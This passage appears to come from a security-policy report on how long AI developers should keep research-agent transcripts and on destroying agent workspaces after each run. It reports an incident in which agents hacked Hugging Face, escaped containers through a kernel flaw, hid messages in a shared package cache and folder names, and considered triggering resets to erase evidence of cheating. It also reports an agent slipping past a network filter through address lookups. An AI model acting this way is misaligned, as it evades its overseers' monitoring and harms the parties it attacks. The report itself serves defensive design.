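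Developers have both legal and security reasons to keep logs only briefly. Steptoe points out that litigants usually have to infer what a company knew from emails, drafts and calendars, whereas agents record their information and intentions in writing. Those records could matter in a patent or trade-secret case, where the outcome can depend on whether a company knew it was doing wrong. Whether courts will treat what an agent wrote as the company's own knowledge is not yet clear. A company can defend a short retention limit it adopted well before any dispute, but introducing one the week after an incident would look like concealment.

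### The secrecy that trade-secret law requires

Trade-secret law favors fewer copies and tighter access. US federal law protects a secret only while its owner takes "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. In Bloomberg Government, Pierce and Phemester warn that a company can lose secrecy merely because a system retains, reuses or redistributes the information. They advise against giving confidential material to agents that keep it between sessions, unless the company controls the environment and can enforce deletion and audits. A laboratory that let every employee and several vendors search its agents' transcripts would have a weaker case against someone who stole secrets from them.

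Reasonable measures to protect a secret don't have to include deletion. One encrypted copy that few people can open is probably better evidence of care than a dozen loosely guarded copies that expire after 30 days. Old records can also help the owner in court, where it has to identify the secret and may need to show that it developed the method before the defendant did. Courts can restrict who sees such evidence. These legal protections do little against a foreign intelligence service, which is unlikely to appear in court.

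Agents' records may also contain other people's secrets. OpenAI's agents copied private data and source code from Hugging Face, and some of it is presumably in their transcripts. Hugging Face might want those copies destroyed, while the attorneys general want them kept. According to Pierce and Phemester, the FTC made a company delete improperly obtained biometric data and the models trained on it in *FTC v. Everalbum*. A developer facing both demands would do best to lock the files away until the hold ends and keep them out of training.

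### Clem Delangue's call to publish agent traces

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require much more than a short report. After the attack, he called for companies to disclose cyberattacks by their agents and publish the traces, which he described as "what the engineers asked the agents, and then what steps the agents took". The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* reports his view that investigators could then tell whether a person, the surrounding system or the model was at fault, and other companies could learn from the failure.

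Arnold and Llerena's analysis supports part of this. They list questions that a brief report wouldn't answer, such as what prompts and incentives the agents had and how hard it was to escape the test environment. They also credit much of the early insight into the incident to outside experts who had only public facts to work from.

The objection to disclosure is that traces can reveal a developer's methods to its competitors. OpenAI limited how much raw reasoning METR could publish, so it would surely resist publishing whole transcripts. Traces of an attack may also contain the victim's working credentials and details of its unpatched weaknesses. Arnold and Llerena accept that these worries are real, and want any disclosure law to include clear confidentiality rules.

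The Next Web compares the proposal to data-breach laws, but those require a company to announce that records have leaked, not to publish them. The comparison supports mandatory notice better than mandatory disclosure of traces. Delangue's description doesn't mention chains of thought. Leaving them out would protect much research know-how but remove the best evidence of why the agents attacked. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in the report and giving full ones to investigators who ask, which would preserve most of the benefit at less risk.

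A law of this kind would also need to set how long developers must keep the traces. Otherwise, a developer could publish less by deleting its logs sooner. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments, where a company has a reason to assess less if it must report only what its assessments find and no law sets a minimum standard for them.

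## Deciding when to delete records

Unless a legal hold applies, a developer can mostly choose its own retention limits. The simple model below helps compare them. Its inputs are invented for illustration, so it doesn't predict how often thefts will happen or what they will cost.

### What a retention limit saves

Suppose records arrive at rate r, and each is worth v to a thief on the day an agent writes it. That value then declines at a continuous rate k. Breaches that copy everything in storage happen at rate h, and the owner deletes every record at age T. The expected yearly loss is:

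expected yearly loss = h × r × v × (1 − e^(−kT)) ÷ k

The part of the formula after h is the current value of the whole archive, from today's records to those about to reach the limit. Multiplying by h gives an average over many years, most of which pass without a breach. The model counts the thief's gain as the owner's loss, although the two can differ.

A record's half-life is the time it takes for the record to become half as valuable to a thief. It equals 0.69 ÷ k and is easier to picture than k. The term in parentheses is the share of the exposure (the expected loss from theft) that remains under a retention limit. If the owner never deletes anything, the term is 1.

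| Half-life | 30-day limit | 90-day limit | One-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 50% | 94% |
| 6 months | 11% | 29% | 75% |
| 1 year | 6% | 16% | 50% |
| 2 years | 3% | 8% | 29% |

Short retention limits help most when secrets lose value slowly, because old records are then still worth stealing. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory's agents each year produce records worth $100 million when new, and the chance of a complete theft is 5% a year. If the records' value halves every year, a 90-day limit cuts the expected loss from $7.2 million a year to $1.1 million. If it halves every three months, the limit cuts the loss only from $1.8 million to $0.9 million, because most of an old archive is already nearly worthless to a thief.

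### Comparing exposure with usefulness

A developer should delete a record when the risk of keeping it outweighs its expected future usefulness. On storage costs alone, keeping a short coding transcript made sense if the chance of someone needing it was more than 1 in 14,000 each year. The risk of theft raises that threshold a great deal.

At $100 million for 7.3 TB, a 288-kilobyte transcript is worth about $4 to a thief. If the yearly chance of theft is 5% and the transcript's value halves each year, keeping it for the first year costs about 14 cents in expected losses, roughly 2,000 times the cost of storage. If the developer could instead redo the run for a dollar, it should keep the transcript only if the chance of needing it that year is above about 1 in 7. This threshold applies only to ordinary runs, because the evidence in a transcript from a serious incident would be worth far more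 than a dollar.

The comparison also changes as a record ages. A debugging transcript loses most of its usefulness once someone fixes the bug, but the ideas in it may stay valuable to a thief for months, so the developer should delete it early. The code and settings behind a result that people still rely on stay useful while their value to a thief falls, so if they were worth keeping at 90 days, the case for keeping them is stronger at a year. An age limit therefore suits only records whose usefulness fades faster than their value to a thief.

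Records of failed experiments fall in between, because they can keep both the owner and a thief from repeating a dead end. If that saves both the same amount, the owner should keep a record as long as its own agents are more likely to try the idea again than a thief is to steal the archive. With a 5% yearly chance of theft, that means keeping records of any idea the agents have more than a 5% chance of trying again each year.

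### How quickly research secrets age

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a secret stays valuable for weeks to years, depending on how soon better methods replace it and how soon someone else discovers it. If replacement and rediscovery happen independently, their rates add. A method that would lose half its value in eight months through replacement alone, or in twelve months through rediscovery alone, has a combined half-life of 4.8 months.

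Rates of algorithmic progress give a rough idea of how quickly better methods replace old ones. If the amount of computing outsiders need to reach a given level of capability halves each year, the amount a thief saves by stealing a method for reaching it also halves each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate this rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. They measured how capability rises with computing within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stays the same, and attribute the remaining progress to better methods. Those methods added 0.297 points a year, while multiplying computing by e (about 2.72) added 0.168 points. The computing needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

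That estimate is very uncertain. The factor is 4 using only the Llama 2 models and 20 using only Llama 3.1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four other estimates and gets a lower figure. Three of them concern training, and the fourth tracks how much computing a finished model needs to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, gets a much higher figure by looking only at models that reached some capability with less training computing than any earlier model.

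| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 8 months |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5 times (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 9 months (4 to 20) |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 5 months (2 or more) |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9 times (range 3 to 40) | 4 months (2 to 8) |
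| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months |

A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's post objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used extra computing to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can easily beat such a baseline. Without MIRI's figure, the central estimates range from four to nine months, so a 90-day limit would leave roughly 20% to 40% of the exposure that indefinite storage creates.

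These are averages for the whole field, and a particular secret can lose its value much faster or slower. The transformer is still widely used nearly a decade after its publication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that methods used before and during training have historically brought large, durable gains. A method can also stay useful alongside newer ones. For example, a better way to filter data may still help after someone invents a better model design.

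The value of stolen secrets also depends on the thief's position, because a developer's secrets lose value when people who don't have them make progress. The developer's own progress has no direct effect. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the whole field doubled its pace of algorithmic progress, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold and the halving time would drop to 2.3 months. If only one company sped up, its old methods might stay useful to its rivals for as long as before.

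In late 2025, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 points of each other on Ho and colleagues' scale, and the best models were improving by 0.55 points a year, so the leading developers were about four months apart. One of them would probably have learned little about another's overall recipe from a year-old archive, but the archive could have helped a company two years behind.

How quickly a secret loses value also depends on the thief's hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that better methods improved efficiency over about a decade by roughly 3,360-fold for large training runs, but possibly only 20-fold for very small ones. These figures imply that the compute needed for the same performance halved about every 10 months for large runs and every 28 months for very small ones. A thief limited to small models would gain less from a stolen archive,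 but the archive would stay useful for longer.

Sometimes the owner of a secret publishes it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Kaplan responded the next month by publishing Anthropic's curve. Once these figures were public, logs containing them lost much of their value to a thief, regardless of the logs' age. A company that publishes a method should therefore review how it protects the related records.

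### Intruders who stay

The formula treats a theft as one visit. An intruder who remains undetected also copies new records as agents write them, when they are worth the most. If the intruder stays for time D, the expected loss becomes:

expected yearly loss = h × r × v × [(1 − e^(−kT)) ÷ k + D]

The retention limit doesn't affect D. Figures for D come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which spent more than 500,000 hours investigating breaches in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time, the period between a break-in and its discovery, of 14 days. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who typically get hired under false identities. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, malware that hides in network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days in some cases.

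| Dwell time | Exposure left by a 90-day limit, one-year half-life | Exposure left by a 90-day limit, three-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| None (single visit) | 16% | 50% |
| 14 days | 18% | 54% |
| 122 days | 32% | 74% |
| 400 days | 52% | 88% |

The espionage figure is the most relevant to research records because criminals who want a ransom have less use for training methods. Half of the espionage cases Mandiant counted lasted longer than 122 days, and its count excludes intrusions that nobody has found. A retention limit may protect records from a patient intelligence service less than faster detection would.

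Long intrusions also require developers to keep some logs longer. Kutscher warns that after an intrusion of nearly 400 days, a company with the usual 90-day log retention can't tell how the attacker got in or how far the intrusion spread. Kutscher recommends keeping network, administrative and similar security logs well beyond 90 days. These logs contain far less research know-how than transcripts. A developer could delete transcripts after 90 days and still keep a two-year log of who opened them, which would help it work out what a thief took.

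### Repeated ideas and rare discoveries

Research records often repeat one another. While a method stays in use, new transcripts keep describing it, so deleting the older ones doesn't reduce what a thief could learn about it.

If records lose half their value each year, 84% of the value of an indefinite archive is in records more than 90 days old. If half of that 84% is also in newer records or the current code, deleting records after 90 days leaves 58% of the archive's value exposed, instead of 16%. The limit mainly protects abandoned ideas, old results and reasons that nobody has written down again.

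The value may also be concentrated in a few discoveries. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of computing to the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and training data. (It measures gains on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts equally.) This evidence covers a decade of published research, and one company's records from a single quarter may well contain nothing comparable.

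A few long-lived secrets can strengthen the case for a retention limit. Suppose 90% of the value of new records has a three-month half-life, and 10% has a five-year half-life. Under indefinite storage, the long-lived part builds up until it accounts for 69% of the exposure. A 90-day limit would then leave 18% of the exposure, compared with 50% if all the value had a three-month half-life. A developer that considers only how quickly typical records age will underestimate how much deletion reduces exposure.

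Because value is concentrated in a few records, a single retention limit for all records is also poorly suited to the problem. If staff can recognize the most valuable records, they should move them out of the general archive immediately instead of shortening the limit for everything. Often they won't recognize them in time, because an idea may look ordinary until a larger experiment succeeds.

### The 73-day delay

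In one real case, the Hugging Face incident, the May 8 transcript was 73 days old when OpenAI made the connection, so a 90-day limit would have preserved it but a 30-day limit would not.

With the invented inputs above, extending the limit from 30 days to 90 raises the expected loss by about $0.7 million a year if the half-life is one year, or $0.5 million if it is three months. If such an incident happened once a decade, the extra 60 days of records would have to be worth roughly $5 million to $7 million to the investigation to justify the longer limit. That could be reasonable for a company facing subpoenas and a possible repeat of the attack, but the calculation depends entirely on guesses about theft.

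One case is a poor basis for choosing a limit. Suppose delays like this one follow an exponential distribution, in which longer delays are steadily rarer. A single delay of 73 days is consistent, at the 95% level, with an average of anywhere from 20 days to almost eight years. Even if the true average were exactly 73 days, the first trace would be more than 90 days old at discovery in about 29% of incidents. A developer should record the delay in each of its own incidents, including minor ones, and adjust its limit as it learns more.

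### Published defaults

Companies that sell logging tools have faced similar choices, though mostly for customer-facing software. Datadog's *Data Retention Periods* lists the defaults for its widely used monitoring service. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* gives general advice on agent logs. Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts* covers records that agents leave.

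| Publisher | Detailed agent records | Audit and security records |
|---|---|---|
| Datadog | 15 days by default, with options up to 90 days in production and 365 days for experiments | Audit logs 90 days, security signals 15 months |
| AWS | Debug logs 7 to 14 days, operational logs 30 to 90 days | Compliance logs 1 to 7 years |
| Microsoft | Traces and session snapshots at least 90 days | Audit logs at least 3 years |

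For security logs in general, AWS's *Identify appropriate log retention* says customers usually keep 3 to 12 months of logs ready to search and some logs for up to seven years.

All three companies keep detailed traces for weeks or months and most audit or security records for longer. The same approach suits research agents, provided the logs kept longer record events and leave out the reasoning. But AWS recommends including an agent's "decision rationale" in structured logs. If a laboratory followed that advice and classed the logs as compliance records, it could keep some of its most sensitive text for seven years.

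The reasons behind these periods don't apply well to research laboratories. AWS recommends short limits for debug logs because they are expensive to keep, whereas storing a laboratory's text costs little. Microsoft sets minimum periods, so a company could comply without ever deleting anything. Datadog's 15 days would be risky. On July 20, the first message on the agents' main board was 12 days old, so under that limit OpenAI would have had three days to stop the deletion before it lost the start of the attack.

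Performance profiles show where a program spends its time. Datadog deletes a profile after eight days if nobody has opened it, but keeps it for a year if someone has. Opening a record is a fair sign that it is useful. The rule would work badly for agent transcripts if AI auditors read all of them, because every transcript would then count as opened.

### A schedule for one laboratory

A deletion schedule has to say what kinds of record exist, when the clock starts for each and what can stop it. The hypothetical laboratory could begin with something like this:

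| Record | Clock starts | Delete after |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and notes from ordinary runs | End of the run | 90 days |
| Random 1% of transcripts | End of the run | 1 year |
| Flagged runs, and runs that exchanged messages with them | End of the review | 1 year |
| Results and settings of failed experiments | End of the project | 1 year |
| Code, settings and data versions behind a result | Last reliance on the result | 90 days |
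| Event logs without text (time, tool, run identifier) | Each event | 2 years |
| Logs of who opened which record | Each event | 2 years |

The 90-day limit for ordinary transcripts covers the one known delay, which was 73 days, and the two-year limit for access logs exceeds the longest dwell times that Kutscher reports. The random sample lets staff study trends in behavior after the other transcripts are deleted. It adds little risk of exposing a secret that appears in only one run, but it will probably contain any method that agents use in thousands of runs.

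When a retention period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. If it starts when an agent writes each message, the beginning of a long run's transcript is deleted before the end. Starting it when the run finishes keeps the transcript whole. For transcripts from training, a developer could start the period when it retires the model that the training produced. OpenAI stopped using the main model behind the attack on July 25, so under this rule it would still have had that model's training transcripts when it began investigating. But this rule increases exposure, because some models stay in use for years.

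Measuring a record's retention period from its last access is usually a mistake. Backup software, search indexers and AI auditors open files constantly, so the period might never end. The laboratory should count only deliberate use, such as citing a run in a report.

When a monitor flags a run, the system should immediately suspend deletion for that run and for any run it exchanged messages with. The linked runs matter because the flagged agent may have learned a trick from one of them that looked harmless. Staff then review the case and either keep the records for the longer period or return them to the ordinary schedule.

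The more runs a laboratory flags, the less the limit reduces exposure. Suppose it keeps flagged runs for two years and everything else for 90 days, and assume a one-year half-life. If its monitor flags 2% of runs, exposure rises only from 16% to 17% of what it would be under indefinite storage. If the monitor flags 20%, exposure rises to 28%. The laboratory should therefore track how many records are under an exception and how long each review has been open.

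A legal hold overrides every limit in the table. Microsoft's policy bars deletion until the hold ends, and for internal investigations it adds a year after the investigation closes. Someone has to translate the lawyers' description into run identifiers, projects and dates, then stop the software from deleting the matching records before its next scheduled deletion. A hold on one project shouldn't stop deletion in others. Each hold needs a named person who checks whether it still applies, or the records may stay in the archive for years after the case ends.

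### Deleting every copy

A transcript can be stolen until its last copy is deleted, so a retention limit has to account for backups. Suppose the laboratory deletes a transcript from its main store after 90 days but keeps nightly backups for 60 days. The last backup containing the transcript expires on day 150. With a one-year half-life, the exposure is then 25% of that under indefinite storage instead of 16%, assuming a thief can reach the backups. To delete the last copy by day 90, the laboratory would have to delete the original after 30 days, or later if it kept backups for less time.

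A laboratory may not be able to remove a single transcript from a backup. Kutscher recommends backups that nobody can alter, because ransomware groups now try to delete backups so that victims can't recover. The same protection stops the laboratory from deleting anything early. The laboratory can choose a short retention period for these backups from the start, or use cryptographic erasure to make individual records unreadable.

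Restoring a backup can also bring deleted transcripts back. The laboratory therefore needs a list of everything it has deleted, and should delete those items again after each restoration. The list should contain run identifiers rather than descriptions of the research. Microsoft's policy requires the company to record who deleted what and when, and to keep that record for a year, which is long enough if no backup is kept for more than a year. The policy doesn't mention replicas, backups or vendors' copies, so a laboratory that adopted it would have to add its own rules for them.

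Vendors need the same limits in their contracts and software settings. If a laboratory deletes transcripts after 30 days but sends them to a monitoring service that keeps them for 90, its real limit is 90 days. Datadog keeps datasets for three years by default, so an engineer who copies a trace into a dataset may keep it for three years instead of 15 days. Kutscher also reports that attackers break into software vendors to steal keys that open customers' systems, which is another reason to check what vendors hold.

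A complete deletion would go through these steps:

1. The software lists every record past its limit and removes any under a hold or an open review.
2. It deletes the originals and tells replicas, search indexes and caches to do the same.
3. It sends the list to each vendor and waits for confirmation.
4. It checks when the last backup containing each record will expire.
5. It marks a deletion as complete only when no known copy remains.

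Some copies of the logs won't be on anyone's list. In the Hugging Face incident, agents stored files in an outside company's service and sent results through public text-sharing sites. On July 20, OpenAI began to preserve and remove the files it had found in that service. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the main model's family, but on July 29 they found another checkpoint still running. They had missed it during an emergency, so a company could easily miss a folder of old transcripts too.

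Regular checks can find some of these leftovers. The laboratory could check the age of the oldest transcript in each store every day, and investigate any that is past its limit and has no approved exception. It could also plant a harmless transcript containing a unique phrase, let it expire, search every system for the phrase, and ask every vendor to do the same. If the phrase turns up, the laboratory has found a copy that its deletion software missed.

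## Temporary workspaces that are destroyed after each run

A laboratory can give each run a temporary workspace, a container or virtual machine that it creates for that run and destroys afterwards. Doing so removes many of the copies that a deletion schedule would otherwise have to find and delete. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the most common way to run agents' code is to start a fresh container for each task and destroy it at the end.

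Destroying the workspace after each run removes the agent's working copies, such as downloaded files, half-finished code and scratch notes. Suppose an agent at the hypothetical laboratory saves everything it writes in its workspace. A thief who broke in after a year would find 7.3 GB of text, compared with at most 20 MB if the laboratory replaced the workspace every day. But if the laboratory also sends all that text to an archive, a thief who reaches the archive still gets the full 7.3 GB.

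### From clean image to destruction

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that gives each agent job its own virtual machine. This early version can run the virtual machines on only one host computer, but it manages each workspace from creation to deletion.

The workspace starts from an image, a saved template of the operating system and tools. Tracekit Box makes the image read-only and stores in memory any files the agent writes outside the project folder, so those files disappear with the workspace. Outside that folder, an attacker who breaks into one run finds nothing from the previous run and can't leave spyware for the next. This works only if the image is clean, because every run gets a copy of any password or secret code an engineer saves in it.

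The agent then needs code and data. Tracekit Box copies the project's current files but leaves out the version history and the files that usually contain credentials. An intruder would get the current method but not the abandoned versions, which stay in the main repository. The drawback is that research agents may need that history to see what others have tried.

The agent also needs credentials for the services it uses. If a key expires when the run ends, a thief who later finds it in a transcript can't use it. Tracekit Box keeps the real key out of the workspace. The agent sees a placeholder, and the host replaces it with the real key in requests to approved services. If the agent prints its configuration, only the placeholder ends up in the transcript. An intruder could still use the service through the agent's connection until the run ends.

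During the run, anyone who controls the workspace can read the code, data and notes in it, so the main defense is to limit what can leave. Tracekit Box's virtual machine has no network card, and all its traffic goes through the host. The host allows connections to listed sites and normally holds others for up to two minutes while a person decides whether to allow them. The host also looks up website addresses itself. Ghosh cites a case from September 2026 in which an OpenAI research agent reached an outside chatbot through address lookups, which its network filter didn't cover. Tracekit Box doesn't judge what an agent sends to an approved site, so an intruder could still send research out through one.

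When the agent finishes, Tracekit Box exports its changes as a list of edits. It applies them to the project only after a separate program that the agent can't reach has approved each file. This makes it harder for a compromised agent to slip harmful code into the project, but the exported work remains after the run ends.

The host then destroys the workspace's disk and memory. Deleting a virtual disk often only marks its space as free, so the old data stays on the physical drive until something overwrites it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore include secure deletion at ISL3, by overwriting the data, destroying the drive or destroying the encryption key. Secure deletion prevents a thief who arrives later from recovering the working copies, but a thief who already controls the host can still copy each new workspace while it runs.

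### Containers and virtual machines

All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to memory, files and devices. The kernel keeps programs in different containers separate, so a flaw in it can let a program in one container reach the others. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the software that simulates the hardware, and this software can be much smaller than a kernel and easier to defend.

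*Tide* (2026) reports that platforms hosting agents for many customers give each agent its own micro-VM, a stripped-down virtual machine, because a shared kernel is too weak a boundary between customers. OpenAI reports an incident that supports this, in which agents used a publicly known kernel flaw on July 19, 2026, to get from a container to the machine underneath.

A virtual machine doesn't contain an agent that has another way out. On July 9, one of OpenAI's agents had taken control of the virtual machine around its container. Network controls blocked it from reaching the internet directly, so it went through the shared package service.

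Containers used to start much faster than virtual machines. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) says that full virtual machines often take tens of seconds to start, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a service whose micro-VMs start in under 200 milliseconds. Either delay is trivial in a run that lasts hours, and start time matters only if the laboratory wants a fresh workspace for every command. Wang and colleagues' coding runs averaged about 52 steps, so a 30-second start at each step would add 26 minutes to a run, and a 200-millisecond start would add about 10 seconds. Speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer containers for research agents.

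### Exporting logs before the workspace disappears

Destroying a workspace deletes everything that nobody has exported, so the export rule determines what is kept. If the laboratory exports everything, a thief can still steal it all from wherever the exported copy is stored. If it exports only the final result, it loses the failed experiments and the evidence of how the agent chose what to report.

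Just before it destroys each container, *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for risky agent behavior, exports the permitted results, the traces, summaries of the workspace's state and receipts from the services the agent used. A similar list, plus the code and settings of failed experiments, would suit a research agent.

Collecting logs only at the end of a run is risky because a crash can destroy them first. Suppose a laboratory does 1,000 runs of ten hours each, and 5% crash, on average halfway through. If it collected logs only at the end, it would lose about 250 hours of records. That is less than 3% of the total, but it includes the complete logs of all 50 crashed runs, the ones the laboratory most needs to debug. If the software sent logs out once a minute, the laboratory would lose about 25 minutes in all.

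Sending logs out continuously also makes them harder for the agent to alter, provided the agent can't reach the recording software. On the platforms that *Tide* describes, the program that calls the model and carries out its tool calls runs inside the micro-VM. An agent that took control of the micro-VM might be able to change a record before it was sent out. Tracekit Box keeps its signed record outside the virtual machine and stops the workspace if it can't save a required entry. But it doesn't record each command an agent starts inside the virtual machine, so a laboratory would still need the transcript.

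Continuous export sends secrets out of the workspace before anyone can review them. If an agent prints a password, the password may be in the log store within a minute. The laboratory can reduce this risk by sending new logs to a small restricted store and moving only selected records to the main archive.

A crashed workspace may also contain unfinished work worth saving. *Forage V2* (2026), a system for long-running agents, first tries to salvage what a failed agent wrote to disk. If that doesn't work, it starts a replacement agent with a summary of the earlier work. To salvage work this way, a laboratory has to wait before destroying a crashed workspace. AgentS4D keeps some containers for debugging, but records each one and excludes it from later runs. Without such records, a laboratory may keep temporary workspaces indefinitely without noticing.

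### Records lost to container resets

OpenAI's research environment lost records in a less obvious way, when container resets left gaps in many of the transcripts METR studied. METR estimates that the resets erased the records of about 3% to 4% of what agents did after they found the message board.

A reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier state and removed recent activity from the transcript. The agent's messages on the board survived because the board was outside the container. One agent later found messages it had written during a period erased by a reset, and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

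A separate mechanism recorded the transcripts, so editing the log files inside the containers did not change them. But the resets removed part of the transcripts. Recording outside the workspace is not enough if a reset can also erase part of the record. A safer log would only add entries. It would keep what happened before the reset, add an entry for the reset and continue from there.

Some agents tried to trigger resets, and at least one considered doing so to erase evidence of cheating. METR found no sign that any had succeeded by July 13, though a successful attempt might have erased its own traces. A loss of 3% or 4% is tolerable if it is random, but much more serious if an agent can choose what is lost.

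### Leftovers in a shared package service

Each run in OpenAI's environment had its own container, but many containers installed software through the same package service. The service kept a cache of downloaded files so that it didn't have to download them again, and this cache remained after the containers were destroyed.

The part of the cache that held the agents' message board contained about 20 million files and folders. After an initial inspection, METR judged that fewer than 5% of those outside the board looked like ordinary package traffic. Agents could leave messages in the cache using only the permissions they needed to install software.

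The leftovers included an encrypted signing key, which agents in a later run found on July 19. The material needed to decrypt it was there too, in areas that anyone on the network could read without logging in. Destroying the earlier containers had not removed either of them.

OpenAI had also seen agents use shared systems as memory during training. The agents wrote notes there for their own later use or to test the system, and other agents that found the notes sometimes concluded that they could use the same place to communicate. An agent can therefore leave research notes where a thief can find them without intending to leak anything.

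A shared service can thus undo much of the benefit of separate workspaces, because someone who breaks into one run may be able to read what thousands of others left behind. Each run could instead have its own cache, though packages would then have to be downloaded repeatedly. Alternatively, agents could read from a shared package store that only a separate, trusted process can add to. The service would also have to avoid saving the names of files that agents request, since OpenAI's agents put messages in folder names.

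In early July, after an initial compromise of the package service, OpenAI stopped giving new research workloads the login that many of them had shared. On July 20 it required every workload in the environment to use a micro-VM and at first blocked all outbound connections. It also cut off access to the package service and later removed the service from the environment.

OpenAI's longer-term design requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code, with separate layers of network controls around them at the workspace and the cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workspaces can still reach. In this design, it assumes that an attacker may take over any one workspace, service or machine.

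These measures address the weaknesses in the July incident, though the description comes from OpenAI. High-risk workloads may still use a service that provides cached internet content for specific tasks. This service is another shared cache, so OpenAI would need to check it for the same kind of leftovers.

### Secrets that exist only while a job runs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that developers at ISL3 assemble sensitive components only when a job needs them, then remove the assembled version or restrict access to it. For example, a laboratory could keep its data filtering rules, model design and training schedule in three separate repositories. A thief who broke into one would get only that component. If jobs that need all three run for six hours a week, the assembled version exists less than 4% of the time.

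An intruder who stays for a week would still see the recipe when the job runs. Destroying the workspace also fails to protect the recipe if the agent describes all of it in its transcript. The laboratory would have to restrict the transcript as tightly as the recipe, or keep the agent from seeing all three parts.

Secrets can also reach the disk without anyone saving them. When a computer runs short of memory, it may move some data from memory to a swap file on disk, and one that hibernates writes its memory to disk before it turns off. At ISL3, the recommended measures include turning off hibernation, encrypting swap files and clearing sensitive data from memory after use. At ISL4, the system uses no swap file and encrypts memory where the hardware allows it.

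At ISL4, working copies should also expire. An exported file or temporary snapshot automatically becomes unreadable after a set time, when the project ends, or when the copy loses contact with the network. This protects copies that staff forget to delete, but not text that someone has already copied into another file.

Encrypting swap files takes little effort, so a laboratory could do it well before it reaches ISL3. Splitting a recipe between repositories makes daily research harder, so it is worthwhile only for the most valuable methods.

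### Carrying memory from one run to the next

In a long research project, an agent that starts each run in a fresh workspace has no record of which ideas have already failed, so it may test them again. *ARIS* (2026), a system for automated research, keeps rejected ideas in a project wiki for this reason. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), agents that turn mathematics into computer-checkable proofs keep notes on what they tried, which proof approaches worked and which statements turned out to be false.

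Such notes are useful to a thief for the same reason, and they are already sorted and explained.

The simplest way to preserve an agent's memory is to keep its workspace, and developers often want this. *SideKernel* (2026) tests workspaces for coding agents and counts preserving an agent's state, configuration and installed packages as a success. All five products with reported results pass those three tests. But a persistent workspace also preserves old passwords, abandoned code and any foothold an intruder has gained.

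The alternative is to destroy the workspace and pass on a short handover file. In *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a new agent starts with a handover note, a summary of the current state, and lists of decisions and tasks. It can look up parts of the full log but doesn't read all of it by default. Similarly, in the mathematics project, a cheap agent searches a library of existing proofs and writes a memo for the agent that will attempt the new proof.

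A middle option is to pass on both a summary and a full archive. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) describes Engram, a system in which each new agent receives a research digest and can open earlier agents' code, logs and results. This preserves more detail than a summary alone, but an attacker who takes over the newest agent can read the whole project.

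A handover file is small enough to review. At 5,000 tokens, it would be a thousandth of what one of the hypothetical laboratory's agents writes in a day, and a person could read it in about 15 minutes. Reading a daily file from each of 1,000 agents would still take 250 hours a day, or about 31 people working full time. An AI model could check every file, and people could read only those from the laboratory's most sensitive projects.

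The reviewer should remove credentials and details from other projects, and look for instructions that could mislead the next agent, because a handover file can carry an attack forward even after the old workspace is destroyed. The file also has to record which ideas failed and under what settings, or the next agent will try them again.

For most projects, a handover file and a code repository are a better choice than a persistent workspace. A persistent workspace makes sense when rebuilding it would take a long time, for instance because the agent has spent days preparing a dataset. Even then, the laboratory could save the dataset separately and regularly replace the rest of the workspace.

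### Where deleted data can remain

The unique-phrase test for expired transcripts also works for destroyed workspaces. These are the main places to search:

| Place | What may remain | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Package, web and build caches | Downloaded files, requested names and agents' notes | Stop agents from writing to them, and clear them regularly |
| Image registries | Passwords or secret code in current and old images | Scan each image before use and delete old versions |
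| Crash dumps, swap files and hibernation files | Pieces of memory containing prompts, code or keys | Turn them off where possible and encrypt the rest |
| Snapshots and workspaces kept for debugging | Everything on the disk, and sometimes the memory | Give each one an owner and an expiry date |
| Monitoring and experiment-tracking tools | Commands, error messages, settings and results | Send them less text and apply the same retention limits |
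| Shared drives and training clusters | Datasets, checkpoints and job output | Give each run its own folder and delete it with the workspace |
| Handover files under version control | Notes that someone removed from the current version | Delete the old versions too |

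## Encrypting stored records and proving they are unaltered

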